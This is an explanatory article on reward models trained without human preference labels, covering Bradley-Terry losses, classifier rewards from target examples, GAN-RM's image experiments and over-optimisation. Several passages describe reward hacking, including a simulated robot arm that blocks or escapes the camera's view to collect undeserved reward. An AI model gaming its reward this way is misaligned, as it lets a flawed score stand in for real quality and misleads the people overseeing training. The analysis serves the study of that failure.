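# Reward models built without human preference labels: how they compare with annotated data, and how policies over-optimise them

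## What a reward model is and how one can be built without preference labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of a generative model. It takes a piece of text, an image or a video, usually with the prompt that produced it, and returns a single number that should be higher for better outputs. The generative model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule for choosing actions. Developers train the policy to produce higher-scoring outputs, or use the scores to choose among outputs it has already produced.

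Developers use a learned score because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or an attractive picture. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Annotators compare two outputs for the same prompt and record which one is better, and each record is called a preference label. Developers fit a reward model to a large set of labels, then train the policy on the model's scores in place of annotators' judgments. Lambert acknowledges in the chapter *Preference Data* that the labels are themselves only a proxy for what people want.

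Human preference labels are expensive to collect. *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) lists three well-known reward models for generated images: ImageReward was trained on 137,000 expert comparisons, HPS v2 on 798,000 choices and PickScore on a million crowdsourced preferences. Annotators also tend to label the outputs of one generator, and a reward model trained on those labels may do worse on the outputs of another. Several groups have therefore tried training reward models on other data, such as a few hundred examples of the desired output or pairs constructed by a program.

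### One comparison, step by step

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. If one writes strength as e^r, where r is a score that can take any value, a little algebra (which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, goes through line by line) gives

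P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any difference into a probability: 0.5 when the scores are equal, close to 1 when A is far ahead.

Suppose a prompt asks for a red bicycle and an annotator prefers image A to image B. A half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The sigmoid of the difference, 0.8, is about 0.69, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 69%. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, which pushes A's score up and B's score down, each with a weight of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If training could move each score by exactly 0.31, the scores would become 1.51 and 0.09, the probability would rise to about 0.81 and the loss would fall to about 0.22. If the annotator had chosen B, the same starting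 scores would have given a probability of 0.31, a loss of 1.17 and a weight of 0.69, with A's score pushed down and B's pushed up.

This weight is 0.5 for a tie and rises towards 1 for pairs that the model confidently ranks the wrong way round, so mislabelled pairs have a large influence on training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the weighting as a built-in emphasis on hard examples, with the largest gradients on pairs whose scores lie close together, which is not quite what the formula gives.

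The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same 69%. The constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*.

The model that produces r is normally a large pretrained network with a small new part on top that outputs one number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project on reasoning models, is a typical recent example. It adds a linear layer to the last hidden layer of a 72-billion-parameter language model and trains the model on human preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry objective. Training for one pass over the data gave better results than training for several.

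*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that the formula assumes every output has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and picks whichever output then comes out higher. The difference between an annotator's two biases is assumed to follow a logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution would give a different classical model, Thurstone's.) *Lecture 8*, from the website of Lambert's book, notes, however, that real preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one.

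Sun and colleagues also point out that reward models are trained on few comparisons per output. A public chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of rival systems, collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In reward modelling, an output typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model can score a new output only through features it shares with outputs in the training pairs, and it can use any feature that happens to separate the chosen outputs from the rejected ones, whether or not annotators cared about that feature.

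Their main conclusion is that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly to improve a policy, so the exact values don't matter. The Bradley-Terry loss achieves this, but an ordinary binary classifier can too. The Bradley-Terry loss needs only pairs in which one output counts as better, and these pairs can come from any source, not just human annotators.

### Putting the score to use

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces N outputs for a prompt, and the user keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Liu and colleagues do this with ten images per prompt. Best-of-N requires extra computation at the time of use, since N − 1 outputs are discarded.

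Fine-tuning the policy on selected outputs builds the improvement into its weights. Developers run best-of-N over many prompts and train the policy to imitate the highest-scoring outputs, as they would train it on examples written or drawn by people. They can then sample from the new policy and repeat the process.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of outputs to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with r replaced by β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability of output y under the policy, π₀(y) is its probability under the frozen copy, and β is a constant. DPO needs no separate reward model if the pairs are already labelled, but one can also create the pairs with a reward model. Liu and colleagues do this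 by taking the outputs their reward model scores highest and lowest for each prompt.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores more directly. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common variant, the policy produces a group of outputs for one prompt. The algorithm calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the output's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, four outputs with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. When all the scores in a group are nearly the same, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences that may be noise.

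All of these methods compare scores only among outputs for the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry score does no harm. The constant would cause errors if someone kept every output that scored above a fixed threshold across prompts.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from the trained policy, and is zero if nothing has changed. For an output that has become twice as probable, the log ratio is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The training objective subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so a change in behaviour improves the objective only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. Best-of-N sampling also diverges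 from the starting policy, although it changes no parameters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes this divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 nats for ten samples and only about 5.9 for a thousand.

### Over-optimisation

The gold reward is the quality that developers care about, or the best measurement of it that they have. Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, is continued optimisation that raises the reward model's score while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses "over-optimisation" more narrowly, only for the part of optimisation in which the gold reward falls.

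Over-optimisation is different from overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy scores higher on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is a flawed measure of quality. Lambert's examples are answers that grow longer and more confident without becoming more helpful, and text that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them a high value. The two failures can be linked, since a reward model that has overfitted its labels gives the policy more errors to exploit. Testing on more held-out prompts will not reveal over-optimisation if the same reward model scores them.

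Reward models can be over-optimised whether or not they are fitted to human labels. Gao and colleagues define over-optimisation for any fixed learned model used as an objective, including reward models and discriminators, which are classifiers that tell one kind of output from another. Over-optimisation also occurs without a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found it in DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward.

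### What takes the place of the labels, and what people still supply

A reward model built without preference labels can still depend on human judgement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) sorts rewards by where the standard of evaluation comes from, and observes that signals without labels may still depend on references, rules or environments that people created. Human verdicts are no longer the main way of evaluating each new output, and human judgement instead enters at an earlier stage, where it is cheaper but easier to overlook.

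When a reward model is trained on human comparisons, people's role is obvious. Annotators judge the outputs, and someone else decides which prompts and outputs they see and what instructions they follow. *WildReward* (2026) also relies on human judgements, but it takes them from the feedback people give in ordinary interactions with a model instead of from annotated pairs. It reports that its reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters outscore some with 70 billion.

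In AI feedback, a model replaces the human annotator and either compares two outputs or scores one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to Bai and colleagues (2022), who used a language model to label harmlessness but still relied on people to label helpfulness. People choose the judge model and write the principles or instructions it applies. Most capable judges have also had preference training, so human labels from an earlier project indirectly influence the new reward model.

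A more radical way to reduce annotation is to drop comparisons and collect only examples of the desired output, which nobody has rated or paired. GAN-RM, a method from Liu and colleagues, trains a discriminator to tell about 500 target images from the policy's own outputs, and uses the discriminator's confidence as the reward. But a person picked those images, and someone with different tastes would have picked others and got a different reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older and related approach, infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts demonstrations as a form of human supervision, alongside preferences and language instructions, and a hand-picked set of images seems to qualify too.

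In automatically constructed comparisons, a program decides which output in a pair is better. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, take the opening of a web document and treat its real continuation as better than one from another document. Li and colleagues alter image captions, for example changing "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The altered captions are the negatives, the outputs that the reward model learns to score lower. People wrote the original text and designed the rule for altering it, and Li and colleagues state that the supervision enters through that rule. They also used one human-labelled benchmark to choose which layer of their network to read the score from, so that choice depended on human labels even though the training data contained none.

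Developers can also build a reward from quality dimensions they choose by hand, such as sharpness, smooth motion or agreement with the prompt. A separate tool measures each dimension, and a formula combines the results. VBench and VideoDPO do this for generated video. People also choose the tools and the weights, and some of the tools may rely on human ratings. Liu and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that such lists take a great deal of engineering and are often incomplete, and that the combined score need not match what viewers like. Developers often check the result against human comparisons in a user study.

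This discussion leaves out rewards computed by checking a mathematical answer against a key or running a program against its test suite. They require tasks with a right answer, unlike making a picture or writing an essay.

A substitute for annotated comparisons has to be as effective, so that the same policy's outputs improve by as much with the same amount of optimisation. This improvement is nearly always measured by human preference, using either new votes or a scorer fitted to old ones. The substitute also has to be as robust, so that the gold reward keeps rising for as long as it would under a reward model fitted to human labels. It may meet only one of these requirements. For example, a reward model can rank the current policy's outputs well but fail on the more unusual outputs that the policy produces after long training against it. Aouad and colleagues expect a reward model fitted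 to few comparisons to be more prone to over-optimisation, and in their analysis the amount of optimisation that the data can support depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory covers only comparisons, and it gives no figure for 500 unpaired images or for a million pairs that all come from one spoiling rule.

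## What a classifier trained on target examples learns to reward

Target examples contain no comparisons, so deriving a reward from them requires something to compare the examples with. Developers usually use the policy's own outputs and train a classifier to tell these apart from the targets, as in GAN-RM.

Liu and colleagues label their 500 target images 1 and an equal number of raw policy outputs 0. An image encoder converts each image into a list of features, and a small network converts the features into D, the classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the image is a target. D is the reward. The cross-entropy loss is −ln D for a target and −ln(1 − D) for a policy output. If D is 0.9, these losses are 0.11 and 2.30 respectively.

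The Bradley-Terry loss also works. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) train a small language model, the policy, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. For each prompt, they treat the teacher's answer as better than the policy's without anyone comparing the two, and they fit a reward model to these pairs.

### The ideal score

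Both losses lead to the same reward if the classifier can represent any function and has unlimited data. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability of output y among the targets and q(y) its probability among the negatives. With equal numbers of each, the loss from output y is proportional to

−p(y) ln D(y) − q(y) ln(1 − D(y)).

Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)). The raw score, before the sigmoid, is ln(D/(1 − D)), which works out as

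s(y) = ln(p(y) / q(y)).

This is the logarithm of a density ratio. It is positive for outputs more common among the targets, negative for outputs more common among the negatives, and zero for outputs equally common in both.

With the pairwise loss, a training pair has output a as the target and output b as the negative with probability p(a)q(b), and the reverse with probability p(b)q(a). The loss is lowest when the model's probability that a beats b equals the share of these pairs in which a is the target. This happens when s(a) − s(b) = ln(p(a)/q(a)) − ln(p(b)/q(b)), so the ideal score is again ln(p(y)/q(y)), plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Ma and colleagues prove this for text, and Li and colleagues prove a similar result for captions. Both proofs require every output to have some chance of appearing in each set.

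GAN-RM's classifier takes only the image as input, not the prompt, so its score can't reflect whether a picture matches the request. If the targets included more portraits than the policy's outputs did, portraits would score higher. Liu and colleagues take the targets and the prompts from the same dataset, which should keep the subjects of the targets and outputs similar.

### Every difference counts

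Suppose 80% of the targets are good and 90% are ornate, while 50% of the policy's outputs are good and 10% are ornate. Suppose too that the two traits are independent within each set.

| Output | Share of targets | Share of policy outputs | Ratio | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and ornate | 72% | 5% | 14.4 | 2.67 |
| Bad and ornate | 18% | 5% | 3.6 | 1.28 |
| Good and plain | 8% | 45% | 0.18 | −1.73 |
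| Bad and plain | 2% | 45% | 0.04 | −3.11 |

The odds of being good are 4 to 1 among the targets and 1 to 1 among the policy's outputs, so being good adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the reward. The odds of being ornate are 9 to 1 among the targets and 1 to 9 among the outputs, so being ornate adds ln 81 = 4.39. A bad ornate output therefore scores 3.0 higher than a good plain one. The person who chose the targets may not have cared about ornament and may just have picked good pictures from a source where most pictures are ornate.

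Such a reward can still be useful. Using it to choose the best of ten outputs gives a good one about 75% of the time, up from 50% for a single output. A reward that measured only goodness would give a good one 99.9% of the time. A developer who looked only at the improvement would conclude that the reward works and miss that it mostly measures ornament.

The negatives affect the reward as much as the targets do. If 90% of the policy's outputs were already ornate, ornament would add nothing to the reward, and a good plain output would beat a bad ornate one by 1.39 with the same targets. In an example from Ma and colleagues with two types of answer, the teacher gives type A 80% of the time and the policy gives it 20%, so A's score exceeds B's by ln 16, or 2.77. If half of the negatives instead come from earlier versions of the policy, which gave the two types equally often, the gap falls to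 2.01. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so shrinking every gap by the same factor would not affect it. With more than two types of answer, however, the gaps generally change by different factors.

Even an important trait does not affect the ideal score if it is equally common in the target examples and the policy's outputs. For example, if malformed hands are as common in the targets as in the outputs, the ideal score does not penalise them.

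Li and colleagues show that matching the two sets on an unwanted feature, for instance by choosing negatives with the same distribution of lengths as the targets, isn't enough to remove its effect. Suppose the items in a numerical example of theirs are captions of indoor and outdoor scenes. Among the targets, 40% are short indoor captions, 40% are long outdoor captions, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Among the negatives, the 40% and 10% shares are swapped. Half of the captions in each set are short, yet a short indoor caption has a ratio of 4 and a long indoor caption a ratio of 1/4. Length stops affecting the ratio only if the negatives match the targets' lengths separately for each kind of content.

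### Human captions against the policy's captions

Li and colleagues also tested a reward of this kind, a small scoring head trained on top of a frozen vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. In each training pair, they treated a human-written caption as better than the policy's caption for the same image.

Li and colleagues first measured how often the head agreed with human judgements on Multimodal RewardBench, a set of labelled answer pairs. It agreed on 36% of the pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned something that ran against the labels. They conclude that it had learned to distinguish human-written answers from model-written ones. Models wrote both answers in each pair, and the answer the head scored as more human was usually the one that people had rated worse. Length may explain part of the result, since other heads in the same work scored from 19%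 to 99.8% on the benchmark's safety category because they used length as a shortcut.

The second test was best-of-N with 16 captions per image. Li and colleagues measured how often the chosen caption mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. With two sets of images and two policies, the head's choices did this more often than random choices in all four combinations. The largest gap was 42.2% against 37.0%, and the smallest was 41.4% against 40.6%. Each combination had only 500 images and one run, so the smaller gaps could easily be noise.

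For comparison, another head was trained to score the policy's own captions above damaged copies of them. It scored 68.9% on the benchmark, so training on the policy's text was not in itself the problem. But this head picked captions no better than chance.

The human captions were presumably good, but the head still learned the wrong thing from them. Liu and colleagues report much better results with images, perhaps because their targets differed from the policy's outputs mainly in ways that people value. A developer can't tell these cases apart by the classifier's accuracy, because it is high in both.

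### Once the policy matches the targets

If the policy's outputs come to match the targets in distribution, and the classifier trains on those outputs, then p(y) = q(y) and every output has the same ideal score. The classifier's optimal prediction is then 0.5 for every example, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. Any remaining differences between scores are estimation errors, which GRPO magnifies.

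A policy that becomes better than the targets gets a misleading reward. Suppose 95% of its outputs are good, compared with 80% of the targets. The odds of being good are then 19 to 1 among the outputs and 4 to 1 among the targets, so a classifier trained to tell the two apart lowers an output's score by ln(19/4) ≈ 1.56 for being good. Optimising this score would push the policy back towards the targets' level.

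This is not a problem if the aim is to copy the targets, as it was in the original method. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a policy from recordings of an expert performing a task, without being told the expert's goal. They alternated between training a discriminator to tell the expert's actions from the policy's and training the policy to make the two harder to distinguish. They showed that with an ideal discriminator this reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's behaviour and the policy's, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two are identical.

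Ho and Ermon tried their method on nine simulated control tasks, mostly with small numbers of recordings of about 50 steps each. On the harder tasks the policy almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on the humanoid walking task it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried. Directly imitating the recorded actions never got above 60% on the humanoid task, although it needed less data than their method on a simple reaching task. They measured performance with each task's true cost function, so a policy that merely fooled the discriminator would have scored badly.

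A fixed classifier behaves differently because its scores don't change as the policy improves. Suppose the reward is s(y) = ln(p(y)/q(y)), where p is the target distribution and q is the starting policy, and training includes a KL penalty with weight β. The best policy then has probabilities proportional to q(y)·(p(y)/q(y))^(1/β). With β = 1, this is the target distribution. With β = 0.5, it is proportional to p(y)²/q(y), and in the example above 94% of the outputs would be good and 99.9% would be ornate. A fixed reward can therefore push the policy beyond the targets, but only by exaggerating whatever distinguishes them from the starting policy. In the example, ornament gets close to its maximum before quality does.

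*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) keeps a useful signal when the two sets match by building the policy's probabilities into the discriminator. The discriminator becomes D = p̂/(p̂ + π), where π is the policy's probability for an action and p̂ is a learned function. When the policy matches the targets, D is 0.5 everywhere, but p̂ still distinguishes likely targets from unlikely ones and can serve as the reward. This method requires the probability of each output under the policy, which language models provide directly but which is hard to calculate for diffusion-based image generators. Because p̂ describes only the targets, it gives no information about how to improve on them.

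### Outputs that resemble neither set

The density ratio is uninformative for outputs that are absent from both sets. Both p(y) and q(y) are close to zero there, so the classifier's score depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Policy training searches for high scores, so it tends to find outputs whose extrapolated scores are too high.

Robotics researchers ran into this problem when they replaced hand-written rewards with classifiers trained on pictures of a finished task. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains that a policy can reach situations unlike any in the training data, which the classifier then mistakenly scores as successes. The severity of the problem depends heavily on the negative examples, and only negatives covering every possible situation would rule it out. Fu and colleagues had already raised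 the same concern, and their method takes its negatives from the policy's own experience. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training robots, offers the same remedy, labelling every state the policy visits as a failure and retraining the classifier after each round.

Singh and colleagues added a small amount of human labelling. At regular intervals, their robot shows the user the situation that the classifier rates most likely to be a success, and the user says whether it is one. This worked better than asking about the situations where the classifier was least certain. A policy exploits false successes, which are found among the highest scores. With 25 to 75 such questions per training run, the robots learned within one to four hours to place books on a shelf, drape cloth and arrange objects. Image generation could use the same method with little effort, since a person can inspect the 50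 highest-scoring images in a few minutes.

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) gives two examples of this exploitation. Its reward model was fitted to situations with known rewards, rather than trained to classify targets against policy outputs, but the weakness is the same. In a lifting task, the simulated robot arm dropped the object and still received a high reward because its gripper was outside the camera's view. In a stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

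### What changes with a few hundred examples

The formula for the ideal score assumes unlimited data. With 500 targets and 500 policy outputs, the two sets probably share no images, so a flexible enough classifier can separate them perfectly by memorising the targets. Its loss then approaches zero, but its scores for new images may have little relation to the density ratio. In related theoretical work, Ho and Ermon noticed that a policy that exactly matched a finite set of recordings would have to avoid every situation missing from them, even if the expert would have handled it well.

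Xu and Denil observed the memorisation directly. They trained a discriminator on 50 recordings of an expert doing the lifting task and held out other recordings by the same expert. The discriminator classified the 50 recordings correctly throughout training. It also recognised the held-out recordings at first, but did so less and less often as training went on. By then the policy was behaving more like the expert, and the discriminator could tell the two apart only by relying on details of those 50 recordings. It gave low rewards to nearly everything else, which is the opposite of the robot arm's undeserved high rewards.

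Varying the training images helped, for instance by cropping them at random, flipping them or changing their brightness. Without these changes, the discriminator memorised the recordings from the start of the lifting task, and the policy learned nothing.

The other common protection is a pretrained backbone, a large network already trained on other data. Liu and colleagues use the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, because they have so few targets. The encoder already represents many properties of images, so the classifier only has to learn which of them distinguish the targets. A few hundred examples are therefore much more useful than they would be to a network trained from scratch. According to Singh and colleagues, the method of Fu and colleagues typically needed about 50,000 success images when it learned from camera pictures.

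But the backbone also limits what the classifier can reward. A flaw that the encoder barely represents, perhaps a sixth finger, will have little effect on the score even if none of the target images has it. A backbone does not rule out memorisation either, because a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of 500 points in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and image encoders commonly produce about 1,000 features.

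Small samples can also differ where the populations don't. Suppose a trait appears in 1% of images in both populations, so each set of 500 should contain about five images with it. By chance, the two counts will differ by at least five about 15% of the time. If eight targets and three negatives have the trait, it appears to be worth ln(8/3) = 0.98, although its true value is zero. An image has many such traits, and a policy can increase any that happen to earn a reward.

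### Good outputs among the negatives

Labelling every policy output 0 also teaches the classifier that the policy's good outputs are bad. In the earlier example the label is wrong for half of the outputs, and that share grows as the policy improves. Xu and Denil propose treating the policy's outputs as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and training the classifier with positive-unlabelled learning.

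The method estimates the loss on the failures without identifying them. Let η be the share of successes among the policy's outputs, and let L_U be the classifier's average loss on those outputs when all of them are labelled failures. L_U is η times the loss on the successes plus (1 − η) times the loss on the failures. If the successes resemble the targets, the loss on the targets under the same label, L_T, can be used to estimate the loss on the successes. The failures then contribute L_U − η·L_T. With η = 0.5, L_U = 1.2 and L_T = 2.0, they contribute 0.2. Training minimises this contribution together with the ordinary loss for recognising targets.

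A classifier that memorises the targets makes L_T very large, which can push the estimate below zero even though a real loss can't be negative. Xu and Denil prevent this with a constraint from Kiryo and colleagues (2017). The constraint also makes it harder for the classifier to label every policy output a failure based on one irrelevant feature.

The corrected method came close to the expert's performance on the lifting task and learned faster than the standard discriminator. On the harder stacking task, it did much better than the standard method but fell short of the best possible performance. All the methods did well on a simple walking task. Xu and Denil also made some irrelevant objects differ in shape between the expert's recordings and the policy's environment, which gave the discriminator an easy shortcut. The corrected method again did better than the standard one.

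The weak point is η, which is unknown and should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil kept it fixed and found that 0.5 worked best for lifting. With lower values the classifier labelled everything a failure, and with higher values it labelled everything a success. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also uses 0.5 throughout.

The correction doesn't change which outputs the ideal classifier ranks highest. If the method's assumptions hold, the ideal classifier's score is η·p(y)/q(y), which ranks outputs in the same order as the original density ratio. The correction's benefits come from how a real classifier behaves with limited data. In the good and ornate example the assumptions fail, because the policy's successes are mostly plain and the targets mostly ornate. For a bad ornate output the formula gives 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8, which can't be a probability.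 The method forces the classifier to accept some of the policy's outputs as successes, but Xu and Denil acknowledge that which ones it accepts depends on the classifier's built-in tendencies. They suggested trying the method on image generators and left the question open. GAN-RM labels its raw outputs 0 in the ordinary way, although a later step gives the highest-scoring outputs partial credit as targets.

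### Text from very few demonstrations

Classifier rewards for text have mostly used much larger sets of targets. Ma and colleagues use 192,014 answers from GPT-5 Chat. They first train the policy to imitate these answers for one pass through the data, so the most obvious differences in style between the policy's answers and the targets have probably shrunk before it starts learning from the classifier's score.

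DITTO (Shaikh et al., 2024) works with fewer than ten examples of one person's writing. It treats each example as better than whatever the language model writes for the same prompt, including at earlier stages of training, and trains the model on these pairs with DPO. DPO's loss is a form of the Bradley-Terry loss, so the same reasoning applies, and training rewards everything that distinguishes the person's writing from the model's, including length, tone and favourite phrases.

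For DITTO this is mostly what the user wants, since the aim is to write like that person. The human captions in Li and colleagues' test also differed from the policy's captions in authorship and style, but there the aim was accuracy. Whether a difference is a shortcut depends on the purpose of the reward, and the examples alone don't specify that purpose.

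## A reward model from 500 images: the GAN-RM experiments

Liu and colleagues tested GAN-RM on two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and its larger successor SDXL, and on a video generator, VideoCrafter2. Their main claim is that 500 unrated images improve an image generator about as much as a million human preference labels, and sometimes more. Their results support this for SD1.5 but not for SDXL, and the two methods they compare differ in much more than the labels.

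### From target images to a trained policy

The 500 targets and the prompts for the negatives come from JourneyDB, a public collection of images and the prompts used to generate them. A frozen CLIP encoder turns each image into 50 lists of 768 numbers, one for the whole image and one for each of 49 patches. The classifier takes the whole-image list and the average of all 50, and a small network turns these 1,536 numbers into the confidence score D.

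Training updates only the small network. Its layer sizes imply about 7 million parameters, or about 7,000 for each of the first 1,000 training images, so it could easily memorise the targets. Each training step switches off a random fifth of its hidden units, a standard protection against memorisation.

The next step, rank-based bootstrapping, enlarges the training set. The classifier scores a fresh batch of the policy's outputs. Low-scoring images join the negatives with a label of 0, and the highest-scoring images get a label between 0 and 1:

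y = e^(−αr),

where r is the image's rank and α sets how quickly the label falls. If α were 0.1, the top image would get a label of 0.90, the tenth 0.37 and the fiftieth 0.007. The cross-entropy loss for such a label is lowest when D equals y, so the retrained classifier should be confident about the first few images and much less so about the rest.

Nobody has looked at these extra images, so their labels add no information about what people like, but they do change the classifier's task. At first it only has to tell JourneyDB's pictures from the policy's. After bootstrapping it also has to rank the policy's own outputs, which is how the reward model will be used. If the first classifier favoured ornate images, the second will learn to favour them too.

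The finished reward model scored ten images for each prompt, and Liu and colleagues used the scores for best-of-N, fine-tuning or DPO (with 20,000 pairs). They then started again with the same 500 targets. The improved policy generated new negatives and candidates, and a retrained reward model scored them. They ran three such rounds.

GAN-RM replaces human annotation with computation. For SD1.5, generating the candidate images took 24 hours on four GPUs, and training took two hours.

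### The measurements

Liu and colleagues used five scores for images and one main score for video.

- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images. A pretrained network extracts features from every image, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of features lie, treating each set as a Gaussian distribution. Lower is better.
- ImageReward predicts how much people will like an image for a given prompt. It is BLIP, a vision-language model, fine-tuned on human preference labels, as *HPSv3++* (2026) explains.
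- HPS (Human Preference Score) is CLIP fine-tuned on a different set of human comparisons.
- PickScore is CLIP fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes how that dataset arose: visitors to a website wrote their own prompts, saw two images for each, and picked one or declared a tie.
- CLIPScore measures how similar CLIP's representation of the image is to its representation of the prompt. It involves no preference labels.
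- VBench rates generated video on 16 dimensions, which cover visual quality and agreement with the prompt, according to *VideoDPO* (2024).

### Ahead on one generator, behind on the other

The competing method trained on human labels is DiffusionDPO, from Wallace and colleagues. SD1.5 and SDXL are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. DPO needs the probability of a finished image, which these models don't readily give, so DiffusionDPO instead compares how accurately the policy and its frozen copy remove noise from the preferred and rejected images. Its labels come from Pick-a-Pic. Liu and colleagues put the number of labels at a million, but *ToPO* (2026), which follows the same procedure, reports 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts after discarding ties.

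| Policy and method | FID | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, untuned | 72.06 | −0.040 | 19.460 | 0.277 | 0.698 |
| SD1.5, DiffusionDPO | 68.15 | 0.180 | 19.869 | 0.281 | 0.709 |
| SD1.5, GAN-RM, best of ten | 68.51 | 0.072 | 19.650 | 0.282 | 0.703 |
| SD1.5, GAN-RM, fine-tuned on the best | 64.98 | 0.217 | 19.980 | 0.284 | 0.720 |
| SD1.5, GAN-RM, DPO | 63.61 | 0.240 | 20.032 | 0.281 | 0.710 |
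| SDXL, untuned | 62.83 | 0.790 | 21.235 | 0.293 | 0.744 |
| SDXL, DiffusionDPO | 63.24 | 1.033 | 21.628 | 0.301 | 0.765 |
| SDXL, GAN-RM, best of ten | 62.05 | 0.890 | 21.311 | 0.297 | 0.753 |
| SDXL, GAN-RM, fine-tuned on the best | 61.74 | 0.915 | 21.275 | 0.297 | 0.756 |
| SDXL, GAN-RM, DPO | 61.95 | 0.893 | 21.305 | 0.296 | 0.753 |

On SD1.5, GAN-RM with DPO beats DiffusionDPO on FID, ImageReward and PickScore and roughly ties with it on the other two metrics. On SDXL, it does worse than DiffusionDPO on every metric except FID. Its gains over the untuned SDXL model are 42% of DiffusionDPO's on ImageReward and 18% on PickScore. The SDXL policy trained with GAN-RM and DPO scores 0.893 on ImageReward, only slightly above the 0.890 from picking the best of ten images from the untuned model.

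GAN-RM needed more than one round to overtake DiffusionDPO on SD1.5. After the first round, its ImageReward was 0.099 and its PickScore 19.631, both well below DiffusionDPO's. The second round raised them to 0.223 and 19.960, and the third to 0.240 and 20.032. DiffusionDPO had a single round on a fixed set of labels. A reward model that needs no annotators has the real advantage of being cheap to use for repeated rounds, but one trained on human labels can also score new images in every round. GAN-RM's lead therefore doesn't show that 500 target images carry more information than the labels.

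Generating more candidates per prompt improved the results. After one round of DPO on SD1.5, FID was 71.67 with two images per prompt, 69.30 with six and 66.20 with ten. More candidates give a clearer contrast between the best and the worst. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of ten images are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two images, the number Pick-a-Pic's users compared at a time.

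The number of target images had little effect on FID. One round of DPO lowered it from 72.06 to 66.98 with 50 targets, 66.20 with 250 and 66.13 with 500, so a tenth of the images gave 86% of the improvement. (The multi-round results list 66.20 for the first round, so the main experiment may have used 250 targets rather than 500.) The result shows that the method is efficient, as Liu and colleagues say, but it also suggests that the classifier relies on broad differences that 50 images are enough to reveal. They report only FID for this test, so it is unknown whether people would notice a difference between the outputs of models trained with 50 targets and with 500.

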